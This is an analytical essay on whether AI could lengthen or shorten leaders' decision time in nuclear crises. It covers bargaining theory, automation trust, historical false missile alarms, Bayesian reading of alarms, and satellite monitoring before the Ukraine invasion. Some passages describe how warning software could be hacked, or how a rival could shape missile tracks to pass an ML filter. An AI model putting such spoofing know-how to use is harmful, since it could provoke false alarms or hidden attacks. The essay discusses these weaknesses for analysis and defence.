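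Fearon gives two main reasons why they might still fight. One is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If B wrongly believes that A would win with a probability of only 0.3, B expects 60 from a war and will concede at most 40. A insists on at least 50, so they fight. A could tell B how strong it is, but a weak country would make the same claim, so B has little reason to believe it. A may also want to keep the source of its strength secret so that B cannot prepare against it.

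AI could help a state judge its rival's strength without having to take the rival's word. Software that counts brigades in satellite images gives the state its own estimate, although the rival can try to distort the count with decoys. Willingness to fight is harder to observe, and sometimes there is no hidden intention to discover because the government is still undecided, as the British cabinet was in July 1914.

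The other obstacle is a commitment problem, which arises when a country cannot commit to a promise that it will later want to break. Suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 next year because B is rearming. A war next year would be worth 20 to A and 60 to B, so any deal they reach then will leave A with between 20 and 40. A war now is worth 50 to A. B can promise to be generous later, but it will have no reason to be once it is stronger. A may therefore attack now, even though neither country is mistaken about anything.

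Germany's fear of Russian rearmament fits this example, and better forecasts would not have removed it. AI could create a new problem of this kind if one government expects its rival's military software to surpass its own. AI might help indirectly by detecting a broken promise early enough for the other side to respond, but it cannot make the promise binding.

A large advantage from striking first also creates a commitment problem. If, in the example, A would instead win with probability 0.8 by attacking first, and B with probability 0.6 by doing the same, attacking first is worth 70 to A and 50 to B. These add up to 120, but the territory is worth only 100, so no division of it can satisfy both. Each side might sincerely prefer peace and still be unable to promise credibly that it won't attack later. If AI gives a large advantage to whoever moves first, complete knowledge of the other side's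 forces and intentions would not be enough to make a deal possible again.

### Horowitz on trust and second-strike forces

Horowitz's claim that faster detection could give leaders more time depends on early-warning algorithms that work. Developers would have to train them on simulated attacks, and a rival might hack or deceive the finished system. If the algorithms work, Horowitz expects the extra minutes to improve the decision as well, because earlier detection would leave more room for what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2 thinking, which is slower and more deliberate than the fast, intuitive System 1.

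The benefit also depends on whether people trust the software the right amount. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a technology. During the automation bias period, people think it works better than it does. A trust gap may follow, when people still doubt the technology although it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In the calibrated period, expectations roughly match what the technology can do.

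Under the time budget, a leader would get 11 minutes in a period of too much trust in the software, but might spend them planning a response to a false alarm. In a period of too little trust, officers would repeat the analysis by hand, leaving the leader 3 minutes, which is worse than having no software. Only a staff that knows when to check the software can safely deliver most of the 11 minutes. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias.

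It is less clear how a missile-warning crew would reach the calibrated period. Horowitz expects people to reach it through knowledge and experience, which works for a map application because drivers soon find out whether it took them to the right place. Warning crews can learn how often their software raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real attack, because there have not been any. Training would help, but it would rely on simulated attacks.

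He is also unsure how the pace of progress will affect the risk. If AI improves quickly, accidents may become rarer before armed forces depend on it. If it improves slowly, armed forces may decide it isn't ready. He thinks the risk is greatest in between, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system but researchers have not solved its safety problems.

Horowitz's main prediction is that governments will be less likely to take that risk if they trust their second-strike capability, because they have little to gain from a faster but less reliable warning system. He suggests this may be one reason senior US officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior, has shown more interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan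 might find automation even more tempting. Autocrats who distrust their own officers also have a reason to want fewer people involved in a launch.

If he is right, AI will be safest in the countries that least need extra time. Software that hunts for hidden missiles would also be more dangerous than it otherwise seems, because a government that loses confidence in its hidden forces becomes more willing to strike first and to accept automation that could falsely report an attack.

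Conventional war could put similar pressure on leaders. According to Horowitz, fear of losing an AI-accelerated war before they can make a reasoned nuclear decision could push them towards launch on warning or pre-delegation, which means giving commanders advance authority to fire. But he also argues that leaders generally dislike limiting their own options, that armed forces want weapons that work and test them strictly, and that nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. The last argument is weaker where the same command network serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

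### Prediction, judgment and advice

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay are more hopeful about the human role. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper and so raises the value of good data and clear judgment, which prediction needs to be useful. Similarly, when cameras became cheap, people took more photographs, and choosing which ones to keep became more of a chore.

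The pre-emption threshold illustrates the division of labour. Software might estimate p, the probability of an attack. It cannot settle W, because how bad an unneeded war would be depends partly on what a country values. For S, an analyst can estimate how many missiles a first strike would destroy, but somebody still has to decide what that is worth. A leader who receives p in seconds has more time to think about W and S, and more need to, because the decision now depends on them.

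Good data and clear judgment may be scarce in war, and "Prediction and Judgment" predicts that AI-enabled conflict will involve "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" rather than the lightning war that the railway comparison suggests. Enemies hide and lie, and staffs argue over how to interpret the software's output, so a conflict might well drag on. A longer conflict would not necessarily give leaders more usable time to make decisions.

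Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, apply a similar idea to nuclear crises. In their 2024 article, summarized in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they argue that AI should complement human decision-making, not replace it. An AI adviser could offer an unemotional perspective, improve data analysis and help leaders identify a rival's possible motives. It cannot feel fear or trust, so people should keep oversight. In a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, such an adviser might list reasons why a frightened government would raise its alert level without planning an attack.

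An AI system that offered several explanations for a rival's behaviour would address misperception directly, and it might produce usable time even if the deadline stayed the same. A president who has heard only one explanation may spend an hour confirming it. With three explanations at the start, the president could spend that hour looking for evidence that distinguishes between them. The argument is strongest when the rival is frightened and weakest when the rival is deceiving. A government that knew its opponent relied on such a system could try to act in ways the software would classify as fear.

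### The case against AI advice

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, is more pessimistic. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), he returns to Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation and asks how AI might change it, especially when armed forces use AI to improve advanced conventional weapons. The pre-emption model suggests that AI-guided conventional missiles able to destroy a rival's nuclear launchers would raise S for that rival, even if their owner was not considering nuclear war. An adviser that read everyone's intentions perfectly would not remove this threat.

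*GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* (2026), from Johnson's university, Aberdeen, criticises the advice itself, specifically generative AI's simulations of what a rival intends and how a crisis might unfold. It accepts that AI could filter out false alarms and lengthen decision time, but argues that leaders will mistake vivid simulations for forecasts. Its main concern is that simulated futures will start to shape the behaviour they were meant to anticipate or prevent.

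This could happen in several ways. A model that repeatedly simulates a Chinese nuclear response to US naval activity in the Taiwan Strait might make planners treat that response as normal, however unlikely it is. A model might also present a doubtful reading of a rival's intentions as more certain than it is. Either error could lead to a loop in which one government raises its alert level because of a simulation, its rival sees the alert and raises its own, and the first government takes this as proof that the simulation was right. In the pre-emption model, each step raises the other side's p.

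The loop is plausible even if neither side can see the other's software, but it requires leaders to act on a simulation. They could have done the same with the war games and worst-case plans of the Cold War. AI can produce more scenarios, and faster, and those scenarios may be biased toward escalation because models are trained on writing about war, which covers escalation far more than crises that subsided.

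The article's evidence for misreading is weaker. When Iran retaliated against a US base in Qatar in 2025, it designed the strike to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognized this as restraint. The article suggests that generative AI might have classed the strike simply as aggression, but it reports no test of this. A model with access to the same reports might well have taken into account that nobody had died. The article illustrates its wider argument with fictional scenarios written with the help of language models. These scenarios can show how a failure might happen but not how likely it is.

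RUSI's proposal to map escalation routes depends on leaders remembering that the mapped routes are possibilities rather than forecasts. The Aberdeen article expresses doubt that they will do so under stress. It also cites research suggesting that stress and excitement can make events seem to unfold faster than they do. If so, a frightening simulation could make a president feel short of time even with an hour left to decide.

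Other psychological work gives some support to these doubts. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence, the planning fallacy, the illusion of validity and the prominence effect among the biases that affect leaders' decisions. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, so leaders may misjudge their time budget. The illusion of validity is undue confidence in a judgment because the evidence seems to fit together, and well-written AI output could easily encourage it.

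In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue that current AI could cause a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information, a danger even when the information is correct. An earlier essay by Lin, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced, also warned of overloaded analysts. Overload adds to assessment time in the time budget. If a flood of AI-generated reports raised assessment from 8 minutes to 12, the leader would have 3 minutes to decide instead of 7. False reports would make this worse. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a near miss that the US military has already had with one, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

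Slovic and Lin's evidence about accurate information comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, reported in full in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In one experiment, participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and a possible nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent did. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, which means that people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

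Numbing lowers the pre-emption threshold by reducing W. Suppose the true harm of an unneeded war is 180 but a leader feels it as only 60. With S at 20, the threshold becomes 60/80, or 0.75, the same as when W was 180 and S had tripled. A leader who cannot grasp the scale of a nuclear war may therefore be as quick to strike as one whose missiles have become vulnerable, and a better estimate of p would not correct the mistake.

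The same participants later saw both nuclear options side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, so the comparison made the difference in deaths much easier to feel. But total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, mostly for the one that would kill 100,000, which now looked moderate. The participants were ordinary adults answering a hypothetical question, and a president with advisers might choose differently. Even so, the result is a problem for decision-support systems meant to help by offering more options. Showing a president two nuclear strikes and a ceasefire might make the smaller strike more attractive than it would be if shown with only the ceasefire, even if every casualty estimate was correct.

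## False missile warnings and tests of AI detection

In the pre-emption model, a leader's choice to strike or wait depends on p, the estimated probability of an attack. Once a warning system reports incoming missiles, that estimate has to come within minutes from satellites, radars and the officers who watch them. AI could help by detecting a real launch sooner, which is how Horowitz hopes to regain decision time, or by exposing a false report sooner. Officers have exposed several false reports without AI, and there are records of roughly how long they took.

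### From launch to the president's decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the US system would detect and assess a Soviet missile attack. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the missiles' engines shortly after launch, and ground radars begin tracking the missiles themselves some minutes later. Duty officers at four command posts compare the data in a conference call. If a threat seems possible, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for warning, convenes a second call with higher-ranking officers. A third call would include the president.

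The table below gives rough times for a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight. The satellite and radar times come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and the radar time is for the early-1960s system.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Satellites detect the launch, leaving 25 to 30 minutes |
| From then on | Duty officers, then senior officers, assess the warning |
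| About 15 | Radars detect the missiles, leaving about 15 minutes |
| The last few minutes before 28 | The president decides |
| 28 | Latest moment to start launching silo-based missiles, which takes about 2 minutes |
| 30 | Warheads land |

Estimates of the president's decision time vary. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. Robert Gates, a White House official in the 1970s and later defence secretary, gave three to seven minutes in a memoir that the Archive quotes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said roughly six minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* and at most ten in The Japan Times (2017). By all these estimates, most of the half-hour is spent finding out whether the attack is real and carrying out the order.

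A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. One early radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took a call reporting a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

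A president does not have to meet the deadline. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress requested, argues that even a president who received a mistaken report of an attack would seldom have a good reason to order a massive launch. It adds that officers have identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision.

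The early stages of the process filter out many alarms. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 calls about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period reached the second level, and none reached the third.

### Two computer errors at NORAD

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles. A test scenario had somehow entered the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how the scenario appeared at four command centres at once and had the pattern of an all-out nuclear attack. After months of testing, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

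Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an explanation of the alarm that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies in under a minute. They received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars as well as through NORAD, and those sensors showed no launches. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. By then the response had begun, and ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president on board.

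Brown's memo was meant to reassure, but other accounts are less comforting. Eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to another National Security Archive collection. Gates recalled that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then rang back to say 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

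If Brown's timing is right, AI could have saved very little time in 1979. The decisive check was whether the sensors agreed with the display, which an ordinary program can determine in a second. AI that worked from the display alone might have made things worse, because the display showed a simulation written to look like a Soviet attack, and software trained on similar simulations could well have reported a textbook attack.

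The alarm on 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment began putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The command's duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Even so, the alert did not end until 33 minutes after the first false display. The Pentagon's duty officer had raised the alarm to the second level to close it and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step set off other procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had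 confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the same error sent the bomber crews out again.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. The random numbers of June 1980 were such a pattern, although the sensors were working and the fault was in communications. Software that caught them at once would have saved a few minutes of doubt, but it would not have shortened the rest of the half-hour, which was spent on procedure after the officers had stopped believing the alarm.

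NORAD's own repairs were simpler. Its staff had been unable to see what their computers were sending to the other command posts, so NORAD gave them a display of those transmissions. It also stopped using the format of a real attack message for routine line checks. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' in most circumstances before alerting the crews. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's auditors, called both computer failures preventable but said a false launch report from a radar could happen again "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

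### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

In September 1983, a Soviet infrared satellite detected real sunlight passing through clouds, and the warning system classified it as five missile launches. Messmer explains that Petrov doubted the report because the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and because the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov later recalled that he was sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

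AI would have been more useful here than in either American case. One use Agahi describes is comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Software trained on thousands of examples of sunlit cloud might have rejected the signal before it reached Petrov. But the Soviet satellite system was new, so it would have had few such examples.

Petrov's best argument was about how a government would start a nuclear war, which a program that compares heat signatures does not assess. If such a program had replaced him and misread the glare, the false report would have gone up the chain of command. If he had kept his post and worked with the program, he might have stopped doubting it. Part of his scepticism came from the system's short record, and an officer who had watched a program perform well for ten years would have had less reason to overrule it.

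On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket climb from the Norwegian coast on a path that resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. In the usual account, the alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase and lasted about eight minutes, until the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their territory. Some specialists doubt that Russian commanders ever considered the rocket a serious threat.

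The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, so software that separates missiles from clutter would only have confirmed the alarm. A program that checked each launch against a list of announced ones could have ended the alarm in seconds, provided that somebody had entered the Norwegian notice. It would still have been a person's job to doubt the alarm, but that person would have had better evidence.

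### What tests of AI detection have measured

Northrop Grumman, a US defence company, has developed software called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space Force's infrared satellites. A track is a moving signal that might be a missile. C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that the software learns from real-world data and uses characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude to identify tracks that are probably not missiles. John Stengel, a Northrop director, said that more sensitive satellites produce more false tracks. The article gives no performance figures.

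Sodders (2023) writes in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, published by the Space Force, that the service's staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a proof-of-concept study using more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the project's software cut false tracks by 80 percent and discarded no real events. The trade press repeated the 80 percent figure, for example in Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*.

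At those rates, only five or six of a month's events are real. Removing 80 percent of the false ones would cut the operators' load from about 6,500 events to about 1,300, but would still leave about 240 false alarms for each real event.

The result for real events is harder to judge because Sodders does not say how many the study included. At the usual ratio, 100,000 tracks would contain only about 83 real events. Even if the software caught all 83, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A miss rate that high could matter a great deal if an attack involved only one missile, though it would hardly matter if the attack involved hundreds.

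It is also unclear whether operators would see the tracks that the software rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see, but Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. Hiding these tracks would save more time but deny operators the chance to object. Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025, and no results from operational use appear to be public. In September 2025 a warning squadron accepted new data-processing software, which Space Operations Command described as improving speed and accuracy.

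Even a perfect version of Northrop's software would not have prevented any of the four alarms that reached NORAD's second level in 1979 and 1980. One began when a radar picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The test scenario and the faulty chip caused two more. The fourth began when the Soviets launched four submarine missiles for training and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. Petrov's alarm is the one this kind of software addresses.

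Recognizing a missile is a different task from recognizing an attack, and the US Army has seen a similar difference between recognizing targets and analyzing intelligence. Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that AI had "really earned its place" in target recognition, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*.

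The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, wants software that does more of the interpretation. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes its plan to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and intelligence reports into a single, constantly updated account of missile and space threats. The software should distinguish objects that fly close together, which existing tools struggle to do, and attach a confidence score to each alert. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably two. This was a call for proposals, due in late September, so there are no test results yet.

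The officers in 1979 and 1980 spent their minutes working out whether their sources agreed, and slow computers were not the main problem. The planned software could help compare sources if its confidence scores are sound, which is harder to achieve than a five-second response.

### What an alarm says about the chance of attack

The meaning of an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the sensor's record:

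chance of attack after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose that a sensor detects practically every attack and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, or about once every three years. On a calm night, suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million. A billion such nights would bring 1,000 attacks and about a million false alarms, so an alarm would mean only about a 0.1 percent chance of attack. In a severe crisis the prior might be 1 percent. The same alarm from the same sensor then means

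0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

or a 91 percent chance of attack.

A second sensor can greatly change these results. In the table, the second sensor is assumed to have the same false-alarm rate as the first and to miss one attack in 100.

| Invented case | Calm night (prior of one in a million) | Crisis (prior of 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| One sensor raises an alarm, after AI has cut its false alarms by 80% | 0.5% | 98% |
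| A second, independent sensor also raises an alarm | About 50% | 99.99% |
| The second sensor stays silent | 0.001% | 9% |

In a crisis, a 91 percent probability that an alarm is real is just over the 90 percent threshold from the first pre-emption example, so that leader would strike. About one such alarm in eleven would be false. Better filtering would raise the probability to 98 percent, making false alarms rarer but more persuasive when they occurred. If a second sensor detected nothing, the estimate would fall to 9 percent and the leader would wait.

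Waiting for the second sensor takes time, however. In the sequence above, radar confirmation of a land-based missile arrives about halfway through the flight. AI can process the radar signal faster, but the radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. A president who insists on confirmation must therefore either accept less time to decide or give up the option of launching the silo-based missiles before they are hit. Proposals to end launch on warning would remove that choice.

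The prior is the least certain number in the calculation. If the real chance of an attack that night was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the first alarm would mean about a 50 percent chance of attack instead of 91 percent. No sensor can measure the prior, because it depends on what the rival's leaders intend. Chambers and colleagues write that US analysts consider the international situation when they assess a warning. That should help them dismiss a false alarm in calm times, but it would make them more likely to believe one in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have had worse results if relations with Moscow had been more tense or the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles.

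### Shared errors and spoofing

All of this assumes that the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second, two alarms together on a calm night would mean about a 1 percent chance of attack, compared with 50 percent for independent sensors. The 1979 scenario is an extreme example. It came from a single source but appeared at four command centres, so it could have been mistaken for four separate confirmations.

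US practice requires confirmation from two sources that use different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared sensor but will not produce a radar echo. Two infrared satellites offer weaker protection. A second satellite viewing from another angle might well have avoided the glare that caused Petrov's false alarm, but a fault in the software that processed both satellites' data could have affected both.

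Sensors may also share buildings, networks and rules. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a partly redacted US military instruction from 2011, some of which may since have changed. It says commanders can adjust the rate of false reports but cannot eliminate them. Regional warning, which protects troops from short-range missiles, allows more false alarms in return for speed. Strategic warning is supposed to be nearly free of error, but it shares some satellites and ground stations with regional warning, so a fault could spread from one to the other. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning site must take two separate actions to send a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one, which makes an accidental report more likely when people are most inclined to believe it.

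Software that combines sensors could weaken their independence further. If one model turns radar and infrared data into a single score, an error in the model affects how both are interpreted. Officers who see only the score would also lose the comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors' own data contradicted NORAD's display. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan could avoid this flaw if the display showed each sensor's reading next to the combined result. But the plan also allows for fully automated use, in which no one would be looking at the display.

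A rival or a third party might exploit a shared program. Chambers and colleagues mention that hackers could insert false data into the US warning system to trigger an alarm. With separate systems, the hackers would have to fake a radar track and a matching infrared signal. If one program handled both, breaking into it might be enough.

A rival that learned which tracks Northrop's software rejects could also try to make a real missile look like one of them. Stengel said that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared. The data would therefore lack any weapon that a rival first used in war. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater raised the related question of whether officers busy tracing stray data could have coped with a real attack that followed it.

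Reliance on simulated attacks will remain a problem even without deception. Software can learn to recognize missiles from the many real ones fired in tests and regional wars, but these launches do not show what an attack by hundreds of missiles on a nuclear power would look like. Developers also cannot yet say whether their software would have rejected the simulated attack of November 1979.

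## Monitoring military forces and verifying agreements

Strategic warning leaves far more time for checking than a missile alarm does. Supporters of AI hope it will detect a rival's preparations, such as tanks gathering near a border, sooner, giving leaders extra days or months before a crisis peaks. AI might also help verify agreements.

### How software turns images into warnings

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how satellites and software could monitor nuclear forces. Much the same methods work for tanks and trucks. The process can start with a radar satellite, which sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. Unlike a camera, it works at night and through cloud.

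When a radar satellite passes over the same place again, software aligns the new image with the old one and compares the amplitude (strength) and phase of the echoes. Amplitude helps reveal large metal objects such as aircraft. Phase depends on the exact distance to the ground, so it reveals much smaller changes. The software scores how well the old and new phase measurements match for each patch of ground. Undisturbed ground scores close to 1, while ground that a tank has crossed scores much lower. Morić and Korda show military vehicle tracks that this method found in fields near the Russian base at Yelnya before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The method can find tracks that a photograph would miss, even if no satellite was overhead when the vehicles passed.

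AI can then find the objects in an image, sort them by type and count them. If a base that normally holds 20 trucks suddenly holds 90, the software alerts an analyst and directs a satellite to take high-resolution pictures of the base. The analyst compares the new pictures with other evidence, such as intercepted messages, and decides whether to warn anyone.

The accuracy of the counting is hard to judge. Morić and Korda show an algorithm detecting and classifying planes and helicopters at Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in radar images from 2020. A demonstration at one base cannot establish how often the software would overlook a bomber or mistake a transport plane for one. High scores on public collections of satellite images would not establish this either, because accuracy tends to fall when a model is applied to images from a new place, season or camera.

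Even a low error rate would create a lot of work. If a country monitored 500 sites every day and the software raised a false alert at 1 percent of them, analysts would receive about 150 false alerts a month, perhaps alongside one real deployment. But analysts could order another image the next day, which a missile-warning crew cannot do, so false alerts at this stage would mostly take up their time rather than the leader's.

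Software also cannot recover detail that an image did not capture. Nuclear-capable American B-52 bombers have a small fin on each side that other B-52s lack. The fin is about 30 centimetres long, the size of one pixel in most of the sharpest commercial images. In another commercial image, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps inside a submarine's open missile tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites capture finer detail. A secret US image that President Trump posted on Twitter in 2019 showed details about 10 centimetres across.

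Conflict-forecasting models are meant to give even earlier notice. They estimate the risk of war from evidence such as past violence, news reports and economic data. They generally predict the continuation of an existing war better than the start of a new one, because recent violence is a strong sign of more to come. New wars between states are also very rare. Suppose a model assesses 100 pairs of rival countries every month for ten years, making 12,000 forecasts, and only one pair goes to war. If the model wrongly predicts war in 1 percent of its forecasts, it will produce about 120 false alarms for that one war. An intelligence agency could use such forecasts to decide where to point its satellites, but they would be too unreliable to justify mobilizing an army.

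### Warning of the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is the best recent test of what months of warning can achieve. The dates below come from *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024).

| Date | What Western governments saw or concluded | Time before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Russia has its largest force near Ukraine since 2014 | 10 months |
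| October 2021 | A "significant strategic attack" is likely | 4 months |
| December 2021 | 70,000 troops are in place, and Russia could deploy up to 175,000 | 2 to 3 months |
| Mid-February 2022 | President Biden is "convinced" that Russia will attack within days | Just under a week |

One clue was that important Russian units stayed in Belarus with large ammunition stockpiles after a big exercise in September 2021, when they should have gone home. Later, Russia moved blood supplies towards the border, which made an exercise a less likely explanation.

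Governments drew very different conclusions from the build-up. For *Blinded by Bias*, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 senior officials from five countries and NATO headquarters. They found that only the United States, Britain and their closest intelligence partners, along with European states near Russia, thought a full-scale invasion was likely. They class twelve NATO members, including France and Germany, as "doves" that doubted it until just before it began.

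French military intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian build-up but reasoned that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost", so Russia would choose something else. It was right about the cost, but Vladimir Putin invaded anyway. Sweijs and colleagues call this mistake mirror imaging, or assuming that a rival reasons as you do. Some European officials also distrusted American and British intelligence because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier.

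Ukraine's leaders were sceptical too. President Volodymyr Zelensky thought Putin was bluffing and feared that talk of war would cause panic and damage the economy. Ukrainian officials expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian forces in the north outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

More pictures of tanks would probably not have changed many minds, because the dispute was about what Putin intended to do with them. He may not have known himself, as US officials still believed in December 2021 that he had not decided. They also wrongly expected an attack on 20 January and then on 16 February. Gustafson and colleagues cite the intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo, who wrote that once troops are in position, the order to attack can be given as little as a few hours beforehand. A government may therefore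 see months in advance that a rival is able to attack, but learn that it will only shortly before it does.

Washington tried to use its early knowledge to prevent the war. According to the BBC's *Ukraine*, the CIA director, William Burns, flew to Moscow in early November to tell the Russians that the United States knew their plans. But the United States publicly ruled out fighting for Ukraine, and many allies threatened only economic sanctions. Engelsberg Ideas' *Knowing Russia was going to invade Ukraine was not enough* argues that the West's failure to believe the warnings weakened its collective attempt to deter Russia. A firmer, more united threat might have worked, though Gustafson and colleagues think intelligence could never have deterred Putin's inner circle.

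Putin also expected an easy victory. He had as many months as he wanted to test that belief, but his officials had learned not to contradict him. Russian forces brought supplies for about four days and dress uniforms for a parade. US analysts, too, thought Kyiv could fall within days. They had counted Russia's weapons accurately but misjudged how hard Ukraine would fight.

The warning still provided a good deal of usable decision time. Britain and the United States sent anti-tank weapons, governments prepared sanctions, and officials published intelligence to discredit Russian cover stories before Russia could use them. When Russia claimed to be withdrawing troops, the head of British defence intelligence said publicly that the build-up was continuing. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, places the results of warnings on a spectrum instead of calling each a success or a failure, an approach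 that suits this case well.

AI's contribution to the warning is much less clear. Gustafson and colleagues attribute the warning to commercial satellite images, social media posts, signals intelligence and sources that had penetrated Russia's leadership. Software may well have helped analysts sort the images, but no public evidence seems to show that AI revealed the build-up sooner than people would have. The radar comparison at Yelnya does not require machine learning. The strongest evidence about Russia's plans came from secret intelligence, which image-reading software could not have replaced.

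### When warning outruns understanding

RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), by Dennis Phua, argues that faster warning could make this gap between seeing a military move and understanding it more dangerous. Phua's example is China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. It could have been a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. AI could identify ships and aircraft in seconds, but governments would still need time to judge what China meant and to consult their allies.

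Governments may take precautions before reaching a firm conclusion, because precautions require less certainty. A government might raise its readiness or send more surveillance aircraft. Its rival could mistake the surveillance for a search for targets and raise its own readiness, which could start the same loop of alerts as a misleading simulation.

Suppose AI detects a build-up 30 days before a possible attack instead of 20, but the build-up's purpose becomes clear only 5 days before in either case. Leaders gain 10 days of decision time, but little or none of it is usable. They also have 10 more days in which their precautions could alarm the rival.

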